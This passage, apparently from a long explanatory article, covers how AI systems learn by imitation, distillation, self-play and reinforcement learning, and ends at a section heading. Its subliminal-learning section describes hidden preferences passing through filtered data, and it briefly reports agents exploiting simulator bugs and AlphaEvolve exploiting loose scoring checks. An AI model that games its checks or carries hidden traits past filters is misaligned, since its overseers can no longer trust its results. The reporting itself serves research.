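ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on the conversations did not improve scores for coding or general knowledge either. The imitators had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The raters weren't specialists, and it can be hard to tell whether a confident, well-organised answer is correct.

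### Why distillation worked for DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It learned much of this through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one of these students, which copied R1, with a model that learned from its own trials through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. Both started from the same base model with 32 billion parameters. On the 2024 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model that copied R1 scored 72.6% and the other 47.0%, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, an easier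 set of problems, where they scored 94.3% and 91.6%. Averaged over four tests, the model that copied R1 scored 71.55 and the other 58.45.

The advantage can be smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports the same comparison for a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, where distillation led 60.71 to 58.91. In both cases the student also benefited from its teacher's reinforcement learning, so producing the skill took more training in total than the distillation alone.

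These results seem to contradict those of Gudibande and colleagues, but three differences between the experiments can explain the discrepancy. One is how much of the skill the outputs reveal. A worked solution shows steps that a student can use on new problems, while the answer to a factual question gives one fact without showing how to find others.

The training data also resembled the tests more closely. R1's students trained heavily on reasoning problems and did well on tests of reasoning. In 2023, training on the 6,000 questions in the table above had similarly closed more than half of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues therefore concluded, more narrowly than their title suggests, that copying a particular skill is feasible but copying everything ChatGPT can do is not, at least with the amounts of data they had.

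The last difference is the base model. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved results much more than extra imitation data did. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5 models, which were much stronger at mathematics than the models of early 2023. Some of the gains in R1's students could come from eliciting skills they already had. No single experiment has varied all three differences, so it is hard to say which matters most.

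Copying can also prepare a model to learn by trial and error. Several groups have applied reinforcement learning to R1's students, and one group, Skywork, raised the 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 72.6% to 79.7%.

### Distillation on the student's own attempts

A student trained only on the teacher's text has the same weakness as ALVINN. The teacher's solutions rarely contain the student's typical mistakes, so the student gets few examples of how to continue after making one. On-policy distillation deals with this much as DAgger does. The student writes the text, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point.

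Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a common version. At each position in the student's text $y$, training reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=\sum_v p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities given the text so far. Suppose a student adds 58 and 67 from the right, writes 5 and then tends to forget the carry. For the next digit it gives the wrong answer, 1, a probability of 0.8 and the right answer, 2, a probability of 0.2. The teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is

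$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}=1.36.$$

If training moves the student to even odds, the loss falls to 0.51, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student gets this correction exactly where it goes wrong. A verifier that checks only the final sum would reject the whole attempt without showing which digit was wrong.

A human demonstrator would find it exhausting to label thousands of attempts this way, but a teacher model can do it automatically. Developers need access to the teacher's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Those probabilities also have to be sensible for text the teacher would not have written itself.

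### Can a copy surpass its models?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a system can outperform the people it copies. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. Each network trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

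The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. If a move has probability $p$, its chance of being picked at temperature $\tau$ is proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move as often as the players did. Near zero, it almost always picks their most common move.

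Suppose that half of the players find the best move in some position, while the rest make five different blunders, each played by 10% of players. At temperature 1, the network finds the best move half the time. At 0.5, its chance rises to

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+5\times 0.1^2}=0.83,$$

and near zero it is almost certain. The network in effect takes a vote among the players. Each player blunders now and then, but they blunder in different ways, so the best move often wins the vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that temperature is essential to this in their setting. At a temperature of 1, the network's results are an average over its demonstrators, and an average can't be higher than the best of them.

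The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If 60% of them make the same blunder in a position, a network at low temperature will make it nearly every time. This may be why the network with a limit of 1500 played no better than the players it copied. Players' choices in the data varied less as the limit rose, so their mistakes were less likely to cancel out.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a blunder would have been serious. The weakest-trained network chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time near temperature zero and 22.6% at temperature 1. Its play was still modest. The ratings are approximate because they come from only 300 games per network against three levels of one chess program.

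A system that copies demonstrations can also surpass its demonstrators by combining their strengths. If one player is good at openings and another at endgames, a network that learns from both can beat either over a full game. But in both cases, each good move was already somewhere in the data, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence that the network discovered solutions human experts couldn't. To discover such solutions, a system needs to learn from its own trials, which is how the Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook a version that had learned from human games.

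### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that its developers did not intend it to copy. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher model can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the lists. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

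In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student had the same base model and generally failed otherwise. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the shared weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0+\delta$, with $\delta$ small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, moves by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

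$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, even if the input is a list of numbers. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

Later studies have looked for the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that much of it lies at a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a single vector to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Preferences for animals such as raccoons and giraffes,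 whose vectors had no effect on the original model, didn't carry over to the student.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small set of extra weights (LoRA), not when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 98% of answers when the prompt had the same opening text as in training, and in 13% when they removed that text. The untrained model named wolves in 9%.

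Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, in a model with 160 million parameters. They also found it between different models, though it was much weaker:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the preference exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
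| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The last column leaves out the runs that failed, so it overstates the typical effect between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that preferences can also pass between models when the training questions cover many subjects, which lets the teacher's text carry more meaning.

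How often a teacher uses each number can also transmit some of its bias. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the teacher's lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5 to 36% in the OLMo models. The biased teachers evidently wrote some numbers more often than an unbiased model would, and a filter for animal words can't detect that.

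On-policy distillation also passes on preferences. Tang and colleagues had student models write all the training text and removed any passages that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. The teacher supplied only probabilities for every possible next token, including the animal's name. Excluding animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model. These experiments measured simple preferences, mostly for animals, so they don't show that a complex skill such as long addition could pass between models this way.

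## Can a system invent skills that nobody showed it?

A system that learns from its own trials can find methods that nobody demonstrated, as long as people give it a goal and a way to check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Learning from reward, step by step

To make rewarded attempts more likely, developers of language models often use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model has to add 58 and 67 and usually forgets the carry:

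1. The model makes eight attempts.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, which is 1 for the answer 125 and 0 for anything else. One attempt succeeds.
3. The training program calculates the average reward, $\mu = 0.125$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma = 0.33$, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. It gives each attempt an advantage, $A_i = (r_i-\mu)/\sigma$. The success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.
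5. It adjusts the network's weights to make each attempt more or less probable, in proportion to its advantage.

For a single weight $w$, the last step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\frac{\partial \ln P(y_i)}{\partial w},$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to attempt $y_i$, $n$ is the number of attempts and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a toy model whose only weight sets the chance of remembering the carry at $1/(1+e^{-w})$, one step with $\eta = 1$ raises that chance from 12.5% to 16.6%. The next eight attempts then have a 77% chance of including at least one success, up from 66%.

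The advantages depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, so every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, even those in steps that didn't help. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many trials. Developers usually limit how far one update can change a token's probability, so that a lucky attempt doesn't distort the model.

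To calculate the advantages, *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) divides by the average distance from the mean instead of the standard deviation. If the model succeeds once in eight tries, the success gets an advantage of +4.0 and each failure gets −0.57. With the standard deviation, such a problem has about a third less total influence than one the model solves half the time. The *Frontier Learning* method gives both the same influence, so the model learns more than it otherwise would from problems it can only just solve.

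### Self-play and AlphaGo Zero

In a competitive game, the difficulty depends on the opponent. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points, and a player 800 points below about 1%. A beginner that only plays a master therefore almost never wins. Against a weak opponent, it soon wins every game and stops learning. In self-play, the learner avoids both problems by playing against copies of itself, which improve as it does.

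AlphaGo Zero, from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability $p_a$. It also predicts the winner with a number $v$ between −1 and 1. Training started from random weights and repeated three steps:

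1. Before each move, a search plays out 1,600 short simulations guided by the network. It turns the network's first impression into better move probabilities $\pi_a$.
2. The program plays whole games against itself using these searches and records each winner $z$ as 1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce $(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a$, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The second term is the loss used in behaviour cloning, with the program's own search providing the demonstrations. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.3 and the search raises this to 0.8, the network learns to favour that move before searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

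The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from games by strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within 24 hours of training. This is the clearest comparison between imitation and invention because both networks had the same design. A network can be worse at predicting experts' moves because it has found better ones. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

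AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later played others more often. It learned about ladders surprisingly late, although people teach this capturing pattern to beginners. People had supplied the exact rules, the scoring, the search method and the network's design, but no examples of good play.

DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues then presented MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search no longer needed programmers to supply the rules. The skills these systems found can also be useful to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero. Four leading grandmasters became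 better at solving puzzles based on these ideas after studying AlphaZero's choices.

A system that learns through self-play, like one that learns by copying, can be weak in situations that its training seldom reached. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by luring it into forming a ring of stones that it failed to protect. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, and people could learn its strategy. KataGo had little practice against that strategy because it had trained against copies of itself, which rarely played that way.

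### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used competition to produce skills that no one had specified. Two teams of simulated players, hiders and seekers, moved around an area with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point each moment that all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. Players earned nothing for touching objects.

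At first the players only ran and chased, but each new skill one team learned created a new problem for the other. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps away before hiding.

After about 380 million games, the seekers found a flaw in the simulator. A player could grab the box it was standing on and move with it, even though its feet were not on the ground. Seekers rode boxes to the shelters and looked in, until the hiders learned to lock every box first. Other players learned to push ramps out through the outer walls or launch themselves into the air. Players earned the same reward whether they used a tool cleverly or exploited a bug, and language models trained on rewards find similar loopholes.

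The players learned one game with a few objects, so later researchers varied the games as well. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained players on about 700,000 different games, using software to select tasks of suitable difficulty. In a 2023 follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, players worked out new tasks in a few tries, about as fast as people did. They still operated in a simulator that people had written, where a program could generate and score every task.

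### Searching over programs

A system can also invent by writing programs and keeping the best ones. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which works this way. One of the problems it was used on resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three options each, and certain triples form a "set". The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. The researchers wanted large collections without a set for cards with eight features, which gives 6,561 possible cards.

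They wrote a short program that went through the cards in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a triple. Only the function that assigned the priorities was open to change:

1. FunSearch shows a language model two of the best functions so far and asks for a better one.
2. It runs the new function and counts the cards in the resulting collection.
3. It stores working functions with their scores, in several separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over.
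4. It repeats this, typically about a million times.

This search found a collection of 512 cards, while the largest known before had 496. The language model's weights never changed, so the invention was the program. People could read the program's code. In a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and used it to narrow later searches.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can change whole files of code and needs thousands of suggestions instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. An older method needs only 46, but it can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which is the main use of such methods. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and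 improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

People choose the problem, write the scoring program and supply a first version of the code. Writing the scoring program requires particular care. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, it often exploited weaknesses in their checks, such as too much tolerance for rounding errors.

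### Models that set their own problems

FunSearch works on one problem at a time, but training a general skill takes a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. Some researchers have the model produce these problems itself. An early example was Voyager, a system for the video game Minecraft. *SoK* describes it as proposing increasingly complex tasks for itself. When Voyager solved a new task, it could store the solution as a reusable program.

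In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model's weights on problems the model set itself. The problems are puzzles about short computer programs, and the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers. The model's reward for setting a puzzle is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or 0 if it always fails. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a puzzle it solves one time in eight and 0 for a puzzle it always solves.

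The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming and one program that returned its input unchanged. After training, the model's average score rose by about 5 points on programming tests and about 15 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. The "Zero" in the paper's title refers only to the problems used in this stage. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human-written text and code, and people had chosen the puzzle types and supplied the interpreter.

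*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside check. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another answers each question several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the questioner gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were actually right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The model was increasingly training on its own mistakes, so the method can improve a model for a while but can't reliably keep improving it.

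Faro and colleagues keep the answers exact by having ordinary programs generate the problems. In their example, the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. The settings control how many numbers there are, how large they can be and which operations are allowed. Their system scores each combination of settings by the formula that rewards the puzzle-setter in *Absolute Zero*. It practises most on high-scoring combinations and changes them slightly to find new ones. On a task called Dice, this training produced a score of 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline that had stopped improving. People still have to write a generator for each kind of problem, which is much easier for number puzzles than for, say, negotiation.

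### Learning rules that a machine discovered

All these systems learn by rules that researchers devised, such as the GRPO update. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a machine find such a rule in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. They trained many game-playing agents at once, and a second network, the meta-network, told each of them how to learn:

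1. An agent plays and produces move probabilities and several other predictions. Researchers gave some of these predictions a fixed meaning but left others open.
2. The meta-network reads the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for them.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The researchers' program works out how changing the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts it accordingly.

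The resulting rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games and did better on them than any rule people had designed. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it, so it wasn't just fitted to Atari. Some of the predictions with no assigned meaning changed shortly before large rewards or changes of strategy. A rule found with a larger and more varied set of 103 environments worked better on further tasks. People chose the games and the measure of success, and designed both networks.

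### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of invention, because no one can have shown a model the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. But people have announced many successes without reporting how many attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested five models on the same 68 open conjectures, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

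GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. The two successes took about $20,000 in total, or roughly $10,000 each. The test may understate what the models can do, because putting a correct argument into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

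In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra resolved three more. These are the totals from all attempts:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

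The first problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both work, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $2^n$ if $n$ is large enough.

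Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem may still be a new arrangement of known techniques, and that experts need time to judge how much is new. Their test also covers only solving problems, and choosing good problems is often the harder part of research.

OpenAI published many more results on 6 October 2026, in 722 manuscripts that form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased model and says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures had solutions, many of them from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The higher count isn't a fair comparison of the new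 model with Astra, because OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's limits.

Experts have checked only part of the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 have a Lean version, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Infobae's *Un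 error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

A Lean check shows that a formal statement has a valid proof, but people must still confirm that the statement matches the claim. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution.

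The amount of human help is also uncertain. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people edited. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results.

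### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Rich Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will come to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They think developers are running out of human data good enough to improve the strongest models, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. A system's own experience, they argue, grows as the system improves. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

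They want to extend this beyond games and mathematics by taking rewards from measurements. For instance, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, while the user's feedback determines how much each measurement counts. The successes so far suggest that such a system would have to meet three conditions.

To invent skills that nobody showed it, a system needs a verifier, which is some way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Go and formal proof have clear checks, since a game of Go has a winner and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Other goals are harder to check. A low resting heart rate, for example, is only a partial sign of health. *R-Zero* shows how an unreliable check can get worse as problems become harder. User feedback could correct a poor measure, but only for faults the user notices.

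The system also needs trials that it can easily repeat from the same starting point. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls such a task "grindable". He thinks this explains why AI models have improved more slowly at using websites than at programming. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but a thousand agents can't practise on the same online shop without the shop blocking them. Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, but nobody can rerun an election or the first years of a company.

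Silver and Sutton's answer is for a system to learn a model of the world and practise inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Dreamer that learned to predict how Minecraft would respond to its actions, practised on those predictions, and learned to collect diamonds without human demonstrations. This is harder outside a game. The hide-and-seek players found flaws in a simulator that people had carefully written, and a learned model of a business or a human body would probably contain many more flaws.

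Finally, the system needs a first success to reinforce. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that guesses a three-digit sum at random succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time. With forty-digit sums, it would effectively never succeed. Developers can start with short sums and gradually lengthen them, or reward partial progress. Dreamer received rewards for 12 steps on the way to a diamond, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe.

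Imitation can also supply the early successes. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The game has far too many possible actions for random play to succeed, so AlphaStar first copied human games. Copying alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a changing group of opponents then made it better than 99.8%.

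Language models get their early successes mainly from pretraining, so for them the experience Silver and Sutton describe adds to human data instead of replacing it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives such a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes common.

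## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities?

Together with R1, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length without first copying demonstrations of reasoning. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and trained it on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that compares several attempts at the same problem. A program rewarded correct answers in the required format. On the 2024 AIME questions, the share of correct single attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it went back to check its steps more often.

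R1-Zero's pretraining data included many worked solutions written by people, some of which show the writer catching a mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, produced such self-corrections before any RL. Although R1-Zero's progress looks like invention, it is unclear whether RL created a new skill or made the model use one it already had.

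### One attempt and many attempts

To tell these apart, researchers usually give the base model many attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is again $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time and RL raises this to 60%:

| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
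|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 15% | 92% |
| After RL | 60% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The RL-trained model looks far more capable than the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but they perform similarly when each gets 128. This is because the base model could already find the solution, and RL has mostly made it do so more reliably.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over many problems, so the base model can outscore the RL-trained model when k is large. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to almost zero, the average rises from 6% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 96% to 50% with 128 attempts.

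### Evidence that RL brings out existing skills

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in real models. Their peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The language models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On AIME and MATH-500, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1% of problems were solved only by the RL model. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

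There is another way for a score to rise without new skills. Developers limit how many tokens a model may write, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero. RL can therefore raise a score by teaching the model to finish in time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from better reasoning in 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method starts from the fact that

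$$\text{score} = \text{share finished}\times\text{share of finished answers that are right}.$$

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 50% of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Finishing more often accounts for $0.3\times0.55$, or 16.5 points of the gain, and higher accuracy on finished attempts accounts for the other $0.6\times0.05$, or 3 points.

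Yang also separates a third part, for newly solved problems. This is the RL model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the RL model did the same. Yang subtracts the second score because either model can miss a rare solution by chance in eight attempts.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing answers within the limit. Much of that difference disappeared when the base models had more tokens. On problems chosen because RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Where the base model nearly always finished within the limit used in training, most of the gain was in reliability, which rose by about 3 points on average in physics. Newly solved problems added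 at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved. After further attempts or a closer reading, five still counted as solved only by the RL model.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its definition of a newly solved problem is strict. It excludes problems that the base model never got right but sometimes failed to finish, which account for between a tenth and a third of the gain. The 20 RL models also started from only seven base models, all of which could already reason at length. Some had learned to do so by copying R1, so anything that R1 had discovered through RL and passed on to them would count here as an old skill.

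In another preprint, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and saved copies of it during training. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. Using the same set of features for every copy let them see which ones grew stronger as training went on.

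Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger mainly marked arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the formatting around formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem tended to weaken. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity as it ran:

| | Correct answer in the required format | Any answer in the required format |
|---|---|---|
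| Base model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base model with the features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Model after RL | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in this test, and the paper's overall estimate is around 80%. But the gain was much smaller when the researchers graded answers regardless of format. RL had largely taught the model to write answers where the grading program would find them, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder skills. A further 2,000 steps of training did raise accuracy under the more lenient grading, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

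In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got right only after RL. The pre-RL version solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Even random rewards can sometimes bring out skills a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. They did little for Llama and OLMo models, which is a reason for caution about the many RL experiments that use only Qwen models.

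### Evidence that RL creates new ones

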